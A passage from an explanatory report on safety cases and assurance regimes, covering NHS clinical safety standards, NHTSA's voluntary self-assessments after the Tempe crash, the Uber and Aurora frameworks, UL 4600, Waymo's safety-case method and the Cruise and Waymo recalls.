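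Advocates of assurance cases answer that the risk management file doesn't contain the reasoning. Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, argues in his slides *Assurance Cases and Ultra-High Confidence* that standards specify only the evidence to produce and leave the goals and arguments implicit, so it is hard to tell whether the evidence meets the standards' intent. Wassyng, Singh and colleagues add that standards for software-intensive devices often describe a process for developing the product but set no criteria for the product itself. ISO 14971 fits that description, because two manufacturers can follow it faithfully and accept very different risks.

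The survey that found an average of nearly 13 person-months of work per case gives the advocates some support. Copying finished reasoning into a new format should not take that long, so either the reasoning was missing or companies were learning an unfamiliar method. The survey was informal and cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Rushby concedes that standards can work well in fields that change slowly, because they preserve the lessons of past failures. Weinstock and Goodenough say that a hazard needs less argument if it is minor or if the industry and its regulators agree on how to control it. The FDA also wants the argument to be in proportion to the pump's risk and complexity and to how familiar the hazards are. It is therefore sensible to write full branches for severe hazards and unusual controls and leave the rest as rows in a table. Speakers at a later INCOSE event suggested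 also saving effort by building the case from the ISO 14971 activities as engineers carry them out.

### Clinical safety cases in the English health service

England's National Health Service (NHS) asks for safety cases for a much wider range of products, including patient record systems and software that helps doctors make decisions. Two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for hospitals and other organisations that use the software, date from 2009. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol, explains that a clinical safety case usually has to show that the developer has understood and dealt with all relevant risks, not just that the product follows technical standards.

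The manufacturer writes one case for the product, and each hospital writes another for how it uses the product. This is a good division of labour. In the battery example, the manufacturer can test when the alarm starts, but only the hospital knows how many nurses are on duty at night. A trained clinician, called a clinical safety officer, must carry out the assessments.

*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) used freedom of information requests to measure how many digital health products in the NHS had safety cases. The requests went to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, and 178 reported 14,747 products in use, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Among products with enough data to calculate, 17.3% had both safety cases and 70.1% had neither. Only 13 organisations had both cases for every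 product they used.

The true position may be somewhat better or worse. Some hospitals may have lost track of safety cases that exist, and one said it did not request the manufacturer's case during purchasing and did not record it. Organisations also disagreed about which products count, and NHS trusts reported anything from three to more than 1,000. The researchers did not judge the quality of the documents they counted, and they know of cases that were lightly edited templates or that a hospital had copied from elsewhere without adapting. Still, the gap seems too large for poor record-keeping to explain.

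The FDA can refuse a pump, but no central body monitors compliance with the NHS standards or audits the quality of the safety cases. That leaves review to the hospital, which is meant to decline to buy a product without a safety case. But the hospital also wants the product, which puts it in a similar position to the MOD's Nimrod project team.

Sources disagree about whether the standards are compulsory. Oskrochi and colleagues call them legal requirements, and so does NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. But NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that organisations need only "have regard to" the current versions. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind both health organisations and their software suppliers.

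NHS England ran 11 focus groups for this review in 2025. Every group wanted the standards to stay mandatory, and participants asked for less duplication, more attention to high-risk products and clearer consequences for ignoring the rules. The participants included manufacturers and hospitals, which pay for compliance, and clinical safety officers, whose jobs depend on the standards. NHS England also opened a public consultation with a closing date of 11 September 2026.

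Meanwhile, the NHS form for assessing suppliers' digital products has fewer questions from April 2026, according to HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026). The supplier's clinical safety officer no longer has to take NHS Digital's training. Oskrochi and colleagues had complained that safety officers typically received only 9 to 12 hours of instruction.

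### Devices that use machine learning

A device that uses machine learning gets its behaviour from example data, so its safety argument has to cover the data too. Suppose a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays finds 367 of 400 in tests, or 92%. In 300 of the 400 images, the patient already has a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The program finds 297 of these, but only 70 of the 100 without a drain. It has partly learned to recognise the treatment, and it misses 30% of the patients who still need a diagnosis.

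A row in the file might record "missed diagnosis" with a verified detection rate of 92%. An assurance case would also need a claim that the test images represent the patients the program is for, and looking for evidence of this could expose the problem. Explainability methods, which estimate which parts of an image influenced the result, could help by showing that the program was relying on the tube. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of methods for running machine learning systems, cites work by Jia and colleagues that uses explainability evidence in clinical safety cases. Such evidence is a useful supplement, but the manufacturer would still have to test the program on patients without drains.

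The data can also change after the device goes on sale, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner. The review describes systems in which monitoring a model in use can trigger an update to the assurance evidence and a new safety evaluation. This automates part of step 9 of the ISO process, where a person would otherwise have to notice the change. Such updates are needed, since Oskrochi and colleagues mention clinical safety cases that nobody updated when the software changed. But a monitor may detect unfamiliar images long before anyone learns whether the program is missing more collapsed lungs, and somebody has to decide whether doctors should keep using the program in the meantime.

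NHS England accepts that its current standards do not adequately address AI, and all its focus groups named AI governance as a gap. Oskrochi and colleagues think it is dangerous to introduce generative AI into a service where fewer than 18% of products have both safety cases. Better guidance on machine learning would help the manufacturers and hospitals that already write safety cases, but most products in the 2025 study had none.

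## Self-published safety reports for autonomous vehicles, 2016 to 2021

In the United States, no regulator has to approve a car before it goes on sale. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for new vehicles, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them. NHTSA can investigate defects and oversee recalls afterwards. The states license drivers, register vehicles and enforce traffic law.

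Automated driving systems (ADSs) are hardware and software that do the whole driving task within stated conditions. When companies began to develop them, federal standards covered the vehicle and state licences covered the human driver, so neither required a test of how well an ADS drove. A company could fit an ADS to a car that met every federal standard and, where the state allowed it, start testing on public roads.

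NHTSA issued a first policy on automated vehicles in September 2016 and replaced it a year later with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which was voluntary guidance with "no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism". NHTSA reasoned that the technology was changing too fast for any single standard to measure every company's methods, and it did not want to create unnecessary barriers. It also urged the states not to turn the guidance into law.

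### Twelve elements and a self-assessment

NHTSA listed twelve "safety elements" for companies to consider. The hours in the table are NHTSA's estimates of how long a company would need to write up each one, taken from its *Supporting Statements Part A VSSA*, a 2025 filing to the White House budget office.

| Element | What it covers | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Engineering process, hazard analysis, backups for malfunctions | 30 |
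| Operational design domain | The roads, areas, speeds and weather the ADS is designed for | 25 |
| Object and event detection and response | Noticing and reacting to vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and animals | 45 |
| Fallback | Reaching a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, when something goes wrong | 90 |
| Validation methods | Simulation, track tests and road tests | 90 |
| Human machine interface | Informing people in and around the vehicle; checking that a driver is attentive | 25 |
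| Vehicle cybersecurity | Protection against attacks | 25 |
| Crashworthiness | Protecting occupants and other road users in a crash | 25 |
| Post-crash behaviour | For example, shutting off the fuel pump | 25 |
| Data recording | Keeping the data needed to reconstruct a crash | 90 |
| Consumer education and training | Teaching staff, dealers and buyers what the ADS can do | 45 |
| Federal, state and local laws | Obeying traffic law, and handling cases such as passing a broken-down car | 85 |

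NHTSA invited each company to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA), a concise public report on how it dealt with these elements. NHTSA encouraged companies to say, for each element, either that they had considered it or that it did not apply. Companies did not have to publish a report or delay testing until they had, and NHTSA did not approve the reports.

NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* indicates roughly how much detail the agency expected. Its worked example covers crashworthiness, and the headings include summaries of the physical tests and of the benchmarks. A company could fill in both without revealing whether its vehicle had met the benchmarks.

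NHTSA's time estimates also suggest a light document. It estimated 600 hours for the whole report, including 30 for system safety, which covers the hazard analysis a safety case rests on, and 45 for consumer education. Infusion pump manufacturers, in their informal survey, had estimated an average of about 2,050 hours for a single assurance case.

### The Tempe crash

Six months after NHTSA published the guidance, a test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk as a Volvo SUV approached at 45 miles an hour. The SUV's ADS belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), and one operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* calls her death the first recorded traffic fatality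 involving an autonomous vehicle.

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the ADS detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber ATG had designed the ADS not to use emergency braking to soften a collision and relied on the operator to step in. It had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

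A car travelling at 45 miles an hour covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds and can stop in roughly 30 metres of hard braking on a dry road, so there was plenty of room to stop.

The board gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber ATG had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively, and done too little about "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture. Herzberg's crossing and weak oversight by Arizona's transportation department also contributed. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber ATG had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Less than five months before the crash, Uber ATG had cut the number of operators in each car to one.

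NHTSA's guidance had already covered most of this. It suggested that companies describe their backups for malfunctions, expected an ADS to respond to pedestrians, and asked companies to consider monitoring whether drivers were paying attention. But a company could have published a VSSA saying it had "considered" all of these and still tested the same car on the same road.

A safety case for the test programme would have needed a claim such as "if the ADS fails to recognise a pedestrian, the operator brakes in time". Its evidence would have had to show how long a lone operator stays attentive at night on a route they have driven many times. Uber ATG could have collected that evidence, because the car had a camera pointing at the operator. A careless team might have cited training records instead, as the Nimrod team cited a fire suppression system that did not exist, and no outsider in Arizona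 would have checked.

### The board's recommendations and NHTSA's reply

In December 2019 the board recommended that NHTSA require every company testing an ADS on public roads to submit a self-assessment. NHTSA would then continuously evaluate the reports and determine whether each company had appropriate safeguards, including adequate monitoring of its operators. These steps would have made the VSSA more like the British regimes, by making the document compulsory and having NHTSA judge it.

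NHTSA (2020) declined because it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the information from a safety perspective, and because it considered the voluntary approach the "best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety. It would reconsider when there was more agreement.

That answer was reasonable for ADSs in general, because engineers still disagreed about how to measure whether software drives safely. It was much weaker for testing with a human supervisor, because a reviewer does not need an agreed measure of ADS performance to ask how many operators sit in each car, who watches the camera footage, and why the factory-fitted emergency brake is off.

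### Uptake and readers

NHTSA publicly thanked twelve companies, including Uber, for publishing early reports, but the scheme grew slowly after that. In October 2024, NHTSA counted 59 companies in the field, of which 27 had published a VSSA or at least a safety page on their website. It had planned for 20 reports a year and now expects four.

NHTSA also wrote in 2025 that it knew of no company that had updated its full report, although two had added appendices. By then Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks and cars, had published what it called the third edition of its VSSA. NHTSA may count editions differently, but it does not seem to have read the reports closely. It budgeted four hours of staff time a year, at a cost of $256.24, to read and post them.

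Outside critics mostly objected to what NHTSA asked companies to write. In Consumer Reports' *CU comments to NHTSA on the 2017 guidance for automated driving systems*, Consumers Union called the guidance a starting point and wanted companies to share safety data. In response to NHTSA's 2024 request for comments, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety pointed out that a VSSA does not have to include a plan for sharing the data outsiders would need to check a company's claims. It wanted companies to state where they would publish both crash data and exposure data, such as miles driven. Both are necessary because five crashes in 100,000 miles is a much worse record than five in ten million. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, supported continuing the scheme but said that simply extending it was "insufficient". NHTSA made no changes, explaining that any change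 would require revising the 2017 guidance, which it was not doing.

According to NHTSA, states that require a permit for testing or deployment review a company's Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA) before issuing one. A state can therefore refuse a permit if the report raises concerns, though the report is a summary that the company wrote for the public.

In August 2026 NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page listed 26 companies. NHTSA had removed the links for nine others, including Uber, because the links no longer worked. Bosch, one of the twelve companies NHTSA had thanked, was in neither group. The scheme's paperwork approval runs until April 2028. Both of the board's recommendations were awaiting action on a list of open recommendations that NHTSA still had online in June 2026.

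### The Uber and Aurora frameworks

On 16 July 2019, sixteen months after the crash, Uber ATG published a safety case framework, which is a set of claims that a company says it will support, without the evidence for a particular system. It used a Creative Commons licence so that others could reuse the framework. Uber ATG's head of safety, Nat Beuse, a former NHTSA official, told Mobility Engineering that the top claim was "our vehicles are sufficiently safe to be on public roads". He was also on the panel that approved UL 4600, a 2020 standard for autonomous vehicle safety cases.

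By August 2021 Beuse was in charge of safety at Aurora, which then published a framework of its own. Aurora (2021) described itself as the only autonomous vehicle company "currently operating" in the industry to have shared one. The top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora divides this into five principles, each with a claim:

| Principle | Claim, in paraphrase |
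|---|---|
| G1 Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation |
| G2 Fail-safe | The vehicle is acceptably safe when something is faulty or fails |
| G3 Continuously improving | Aurora evaluates and resolves every safety issue it identifies that poses an unreasonable risk |
| G4 Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events |
| G5 Trustworthy | The company itself is trustworthy |

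The fifth principle covers the company's safety culture, which the board had found inadequate at Uber ATG. The pump safety cases, by contrast, had focused on the device.

The framework is designed to cover trucks and cars, with and without an operator, and Aurora selects the relevant claims for each use. It contains hundreds of claims and sub-claims, according to Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* (2022). By March 2022 Aurora had completed its safety case for driving with an operator on board, which relied heavily on the operators' training and ability to take control. It was still working on the case for driving without one, where the vehicle has to handle a failed sensor by itself.

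### A failed sensor in the report, the framework and a full case

Aurora's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, whose third edition dates from late 2022, has a chapter called "Fail Safe" on NHTSA's fallback element. Each component continually reports its own health. If a check fails, the fault management system assesses how serious the fault is and chooses a response, such as pulling onto the shoulder and turning on the hazard lights. Critical components have separate backups, which according to Aurora have "a very small risk" of failing together for the same reason. Aurora says that, for now, the system alerts the operator, who takes over.

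This is a clear and fairly candid account of how the design is meant to work, but it does not include a failure rate or a test result.

The matching branch of the framework is G2. Unlike the chapter, G2 is a claim that could be false, and it commits Aurora to finding evidence. But it does not specify a vehicle, a road or a level of risk, so a reader cannot yet tell whether it is true.

A full safety case would continue down to the evidence. The branch below is an invented example.

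- Claim G2: The truck is acceptably safe when something is faulty or fails.
  - Context: one model of truck, no operator, one highway route between Dallas and Houston, dry weather.
  - Claim 2.1: The truck notices within half a second that its main forward sensor has failed.
    - Evidence: engineers disabled the sensor 500 times on a test track. The slowest detection took 0.3 seconds.
  - Claim 2.2: The truck can leave its lane safely using the remaining sensors.
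    - Evidence: 200 track runs at 65 miles an hour with the sensor disabled. All ended on the shoulder.
  - Claim 2.3: There is a shoulder wide enough to stop on along the whole route.
    - Evidence: a survey of the route, which found 11 miles of bridges and roadworks without one.
  - Claim 2.4: No single cause disables both the main computer and its backup.
    - Evidence: none yet.

The survey contradicts Claim 2.3, so the company has to change the route, let the truck continue to the next shoulder, or argue that stopping in the lane is acceptable there. The narrative report, with its picture of a truck pulled over on the shoulder, would be the same whatever the survey found.

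Claim 2.4 affects the result even more. Suppose each computer fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If 1% of the main computer's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, such as a shared software fault, both fail about once in a million hours. In a fleet of 1,000 trucks, each driving 3,000 hours a year, a truck would lose both computers about once in 33 years in the first case and three times a year in the second, but a company could in good faith describe either risk as "very small".

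### The case for publishing, and against

Publishing a framework lets smaller companies start from an existing structure, which was the purpose of Uber ATG's licence, and lets outside safety engineers look for missing claims. It also gets the work started before any regulator requires it, and Aurora expects voluntary industry standards to shape later federal rules.

Aurora also had a good argument against the obvious alternative of counting miles driven. It cited an estimate by the research organisation RAND that a fleet would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate its reliability. A software change would restart the count, whereas engineers can update a safety case by re-examining the claims it affects.

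Aurora also publicly pledged not to launch its trucking product until it had completed the safety case for its first driverless operations. But Aurora decides when the case is complete. It published the case's claims without the evidence, which it said in 2021 it was still developing internally.

This limits what public scrutiny can do. An outside engineer might point out that a framework has no claim about operators losing attention, but could not have discovered from Uber ATG's top claim that its operators were looking at their phones. People who find a framework unconvincing also have no power to stop the vehicles. NHTSA can act on a defect, but usually only after somebody has found it on the road.

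### The documents against the seven features

| Feature | VSSA | Published framework |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | NHTSA suggests one; the company need not publish it | Aurora promises to resolve the issues it identifies but does not list the hazards |
| Explicit argument | None; the report follows a list of topics | Yes, without the evidence at the bottom |
| Defined system and context | Encouraged; Aurora names three states and the weather limits for testing | Left to the case for each use |
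| Acceptance criterion | None | "Acceptably safe" or "sufficiently safe", as the company defines it |
| Upkeep through life | NHTSA expected updates and knew of no full ones | Aurora revises it and makes continuous improvement one of its principles |
| Accountable duty holder | The company, which is subject to NHTSA's powers over defects | The same; Aurora names its chief executive as accountable for safety |
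| Reviewer who can refuse | Not NHTSA; some states can refuse a permit | None |

The frameworks' strongest feature is explicit argument, which European vehicle cybersecurity law protects least. Their weakest is the acceptance criterion. Aurora takes "acceptably safe" to mean that it has reduced the risk enough for everyday activity without significant danger to others, so the company itself decides what is significant. The pump makers at least had to match a device already on the market.

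NHTSA and the companies presented public trust as a substitute for a reviewer. That may work for customers, who can decline to ride in a vehicle or hire a truck if they are not convinced. It does little for pedestrians, who have to share the road with the vehicle either way. State permits are a better substitute, but they exist only where a state requires them.

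## UL 4600 and the safety cases behind driverless launches

While NHTSA was collecting reports that contained no safety argument, a group of engineers began writing rules for how to make one. In April 2018, a month after the Tempe crash, Mike Wagner of the safety consultancy Edge Case Research spoke at an event held by Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American organisation that writes product safety standards. The two organisations then developed a standard together, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Edge Case Research and Carnegie Mellon University, led the technical work. UL published the standard as UL 4600 on 1 April 2020.

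UL is known for certifying products, but UL 4600 covers the safety case for a self-driving car instead of listing tests the car has to pass. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman told Mobility Engineering. "We're standardizing the safety case." He compared the approach with the one for infusion pumps. A panel of 31 experts approved the text. Its members included Uber and Aurora, as well as an insurer, a consumer group and the US Department of Transportation.

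### Why learned perception led to an argument instead of a test

Engineers can write a requirement that a brake light come on when the driver presses the pedal, trace it to particular parts of the car, and test those parts. A self-driving car typically recognises pedestrians by machine learning, and nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. The software infers it from labelled examples, so it can miss a person even when every component is working as designed. In discussion notes published by MIT, a speaker explains that traditional test methods don't apply to such software. The standards instead call for an account showing that the developer understands the system and has not missed anything important.

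A single pass mark would not solve the problem, because systems with the same error rate can pose very different risks. Suppose that two perception systems each miss a pedestrian in 2% of video frames. The first misses at random, so its chance of missing the same person in ten consecutive frames is 0.02^10, or about one in 10^17. The second detects 98% of people in every frame and the other 2% in none, perhaps because its training data contained few people in wheelchairs. Both systems would meet a 2% limit, but a car using the second would hit people it never detected.

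UL 4600 therefore requires the measurements but does not set acceptable values for them. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), a developer who claims that perception works acceptably must report at least the rate of missed objects and the rate of "ghost" objects that are not there. Both matter because making the software more sensitive can reduce misses but may also make the car brake for shadows. The developer can add other measures and must argue that the results are good enough for the roads where the car will drive.

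There were two other reasons for the design. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that traditional safety practice had to change because no human operator is there to deal with a fault. The industry had also not settled on sensors or test methods in 2020, so a standard that prescribed either might soon have been obsolete.

### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 requires the developer to write a claim-based safety case and keep a hazard log, but the developer can choose its own design process. Each clause states a requirement, followed by "prompt elements", which are points to consider, such as lightning striking a moving car or pieces of black tyre tread on fresh black asphalt. UL grades these prompts from recommended to mandatory, and the developer can skip those that do not matter for its vehicle.

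However, a developer can't just declare a difficult situation out of bounds. UL (2023) gives the example of a vehicle not designed for snow. Its safety case must still cover unforecast snow that starts mid-journey. The developer might argue that the car can safely stop in its lane, and show that snow is rare enough in that city for the occasional stopped car to be an acceptable risk. This is a good rule because it stops companies from ignoring hazards by defining them as outside the vehicle's operating conditions.

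The case also has to cover whatever the vehicle's safety depends on, including support services and infrastructure. UL calls the whole thing the "item".

UL 4600 gives the developer much more freedom to decide what risk is acceptable. UL took its definition of a safety case from the MOD's Defence Standard 00-56, but it did not make ALARP the test. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes UL 4600's definitions. A vehicle is "safe" if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case, and "acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall risk determined in the safety case. These definitions are circular unless the developer brings in an outside standard. UL treats the level of risk that society will accept as a legal and ethical matter outside its scope.

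UL also left out human supervision. The standard does not cover whether a safety operator stays alert or whether ten seconds is enough warning to take over. Nor does it cover testing a prototype on public roads, to the extent that safety relies on such an operator. A company could therefore have followed UL 4600 closely without having to examine the arrangement that failed in Tempe. *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) reports that Aurora had to write its own claims to fill this gap.

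Under UL 4600, people with expertise from the development team examine the technical substance of the safety case, and an independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, which Koopman wrote, confirms that the assessor need not come from outside the company. The assessor's report states how far the case conforms to the standard but does not describe what the case contains, and the developer does not have to show the report or the case to anyone. UL issues no certificate, and when the assessor signs off, Koopman said, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

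UL has revised the standard twice. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) lists changes in the second edition to the requirements on safety cases, hazards, assessment and sensors. The third edition followed in March 2023 and added driverless trucks, according to *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) by UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), the part of UL that now publishes the standards. The third edition also added requirements for the safety case after an incident, according to ULSE's account of a talk by Koopman.

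### Waymo's credible case

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, was already running driverless taxis in Arizona and California when it explained how it builds a safety case. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) describe *Building a Credible Case for Safety* as "a methods paper, not a results paper". The case covers the whole ride-hailing service, including dispatch, roadside help and the remote staff who advise the cars.

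The top claim in Waymo's safety case is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from the US legal definition of motor vehicle safety. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". In principle, the company doesn't decide which risks are acceptable, but Waymo still has to judge what society would accept.

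Favarò and colleagues look at safety from three perspectives, including a "layered" one that sorts hazards by source. Hazards can come from the vehicle's architecture, such as a blind spot between sensors, from its behaviour, such as driving too close to a cyclist, or from running the service, such as a malicious person getting into the car. The "dynamic" perspective follows safety over time. Waymo tries to build safety in during development, predicts before each launch whether the service will be safe enough, and then checks the prediction against what happens on the road. If the system misses a target at the readiness review, Waymo delays approval.

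The "credible" perspective is the most original part, because it covers whether the tests and pass marks themselves deserve trust. Waymo first classifies every acceptance criterion along five dimensions. The table shows the classification for one of its programmes, which tests how well the software avoids collisions compared with a model of an attentive human driver.

| Dimension | The choices | What the collision tests cover |
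|---|---|---|
| Severity | From minor to fatal harm | Low to potentially high, with weaker evidence at the high end |
| Role in the conflict | The Waymo car starts it, or responds to someone else | Responding only |
| Capability | Obeying rules, avoiding conflicts, or avoiding collisions | Avoiding collisions |
| Condition of the ADS | Normal or degraded | Normal |
| Level of judgment | Single events or overall rates | Overall rates |

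Leaving severity aside, the other four dimensions give 24 combinations, and this programme covers one. It provides no evidence about a Waymo car that pulls out in front of somebody else, or one with a dirty sensor. Other methods have to cover those combinations, and a reviewer with the full grid could see which ones still lack evidence.

Waymo then argues that each criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the system meets it. The FDA's confidence case is mainly about whether a pump maker has found all the hazards. Waymo also justifies the pass mark, which the air-tank case and most of the other examples so far simply state in the context. Its review also checks whether the criteria are sufficient together and whether staff follow the processes the case describes.

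Waymo writes the argument as a table, without GSN diagrams. Two of the columns address Leveson's concern about confirmation bias. One lists the limitations of each piece of evidence, and the other lists counter-arguments and why Waymo rejected them. This makes objections harder to forget, although the same people record and dismiss them.

Safety specialists who did not develop the test methods write the safety case. The owners of those methods check the text for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. All of them work for Waymo. Favarò and colleagues also concede that "well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS".

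### The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework

Developers with less experience can start from a public template. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, published the top nine levels of one that they had developed at Edge Case Research while working with vehicle companies. The top claim is that the "autonomous driver" is safe enough to operate in its defined conditions. Three claims support it, with rather folksy names:

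- "Live It Right": the organisation has a sound safety culture and manages safety properly.
- "Engineer It Right": the developer identified the hazards and designed and tested the system rigorously.
- "Operate It Right": the operating restrictions are in place, and the assumptions about risk hold on the road.

The third claim depends on safety performance indicators, which UL 4600 also requires. These indicators detect that a claim supported by evidence before launch may be false. Wagner and Carlan attach them throughout the argument. Lagging indicators, such as crashes, measure harm directly but accumulate slowly. Leading indicators, such as sensor failures, give earlier warning.

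An invented example shows why leading indicators are useful. A safety case assumes that a truck's main sensor fails once in 100,000 miles, but the fleet has eight failures in 200,000 miles, where the assumption predicts two. The chance of eight or more failures would be about one in 900 if the assumption were right. The company can conclude that its argument is wrong long before a crash. Wagner and Carlan say that such a violation might justify grounding the fleet until engineers have diagnosed the cause and updated either the vehicle or the argument.

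They call a case with these links "live", and want software to show automatically which claims a design change affects. They admit this is difficult and will take companies time. Deciding how to respond to a violated indicator is also hard, because grounding a fleet is expensive. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues point out that developers often don't explain how a given indicator contributes to safety. They propose making that reasoning explicit and adding "meta" indicators that check whether the first set is working. Without these steps, a company could monitor dozens of indicators that would all stay normal before an accident.

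Edge Case Research has a commercial interest in the method, and Wagner and Carlan do not plan to publish the detailed templates for engineering documents. The framework also did not yet cover cybersecurity. Using it is better than starting from nothing, but the developer still has to supply the evidence and the acceptance criterion.

### Aurora's decision to launch

Aurora has described its decision procedure in more detail than most companies have. Aurora (2022) reports that it needed about 200 of the claims in its 2021 framework for driving with an operator on board, almost 500 for driving without one, and about 550 for driverless trucks that customers own and run. The driverless case omits claims about hiring and training operators and adds claims about reaching a safe stop after a fault.

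Aurora assigns each claim to a team, which gathers the evidence. The company then assesses whether the evidence is sufficient. A Safety Review Board of senior leaders and executives receives a progress report every quarter. The board can approve a completed case, attach conditions or postpone the operation.

In late April 2025, after announcing that it had closed its driverless safety case, Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which builds the trucks, because of prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora said the observer was not needed for safety and would not drive.

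Aurora may have been right about that. But the episode shows a limit of the internal procedure, because a supplier with its own reputation at stake wanted the operation changed after the board had approved it. It also suggests that the two companies had not fully agreed on what the base truck's safety depended on. UL's concept of an "item" should bring out dependencies of this kind.

Outsiders could read the framework, the description of the procedure and a Driverless Safety Report that Aurora published on 25 March 2025, but not the evidence. Beuse and Lieu had recommended such a report because a reader could otherwise face thousands of pieces of evidence. In the same paper they urged every company to "openly share their safety case" but opposed any legal duty to have one, because they thought it would turn an "introspective activity" into box-ticking. That worry is fair, since Kelly and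 Haddon-Cave had seen plenty of box-ticking under compulsory regimes, but it is a weak reason for keeping the evidence private.

### Independent audits

Some companies have sought outside review. In October 2024 the trucking company Gatik announced a third-party audit of its case for removing human drivers and promised to publish the findings, according to Tech Brew's *AV companies make the data case for driverless rides* (2024). Two months later Waymo (2024) reported that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had reviewed how Waymo works with the emergency services.

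Waymo (2025) announced the most relevant audit in November 2025, saying that TÜV SÜD had spent several months examining its safety case and remote assistance programmes. For the safety case, the auditors read Waymo's policies on creating claims, choosing evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. They concluded that the safety case programme met an industry consortium's guidance on assessing safety cases and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for the structure and contents of assurance cases.

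TÜV SÜD's audit gave Waymo more outside scrutiny than Uber ATG had in 2018. But the description of it comes from Waymo's own summary, which says the audit covered how Waymo manages its safety case. The summary does not report that TÜV SÜD judged whether the cars were safe enough or whether the argument was correct. Haddon-Cave had complained of the same gap in military audits, though the Nimrod's adviser had at least been hired to look at the aircraft's own safety case.

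A month before the announcement, a member of the engineers' mailing list that had debated Leveson's criticisms asked whether Waymo had a public, externally verified safety case. Peter Ladkin replied, "I don't know" (Ladkin 2025, *Waymo cars coming to London*). He assumed that separate cases existed for California and Arizona, and that London would need its own. An ordinary pedestrian has little chance of finding out if a specialist who follows the subject did not know.

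### When events contradict the case

The most severe test of these arrangements was a crash involving Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

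Pulling over is usually the right response to a collision. A safety case might therefore claim that "after a collision, the car leaves the traffic lane and stops", without stating the assumption that nobody is under the car. The manoeuvre could pass every track test without anybody noticing that assumption. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road testing alone was therefore unlikely to reveal the problem, and somebody had to think of it in advance, which is what prompts and outside reviewers are for.

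California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after such a collision. It later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Because Cruise did not publish a full safety case, outsiders can't tell which claim it withdrew or whether it looked for the same hidden assumption elsewhere.

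In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because the software could drive into chains, gates and similar barriers, a problem it had already corrected across the fleet. In December 2025, it recalled more than 3,000 because cars had passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, said violations had continued after Waymo told it the software had been updated, which suggests that Waymo had inadequate evidence that the update worked. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

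A revised safety case would explain not only the defect and the remedy, as a recall notice does, but also why the old evidence had looked sufficient and which other claims relied on the same kind of evidence. Waymo's method provides for such a revision, and the company may well have made one, but nobody outside it can check.

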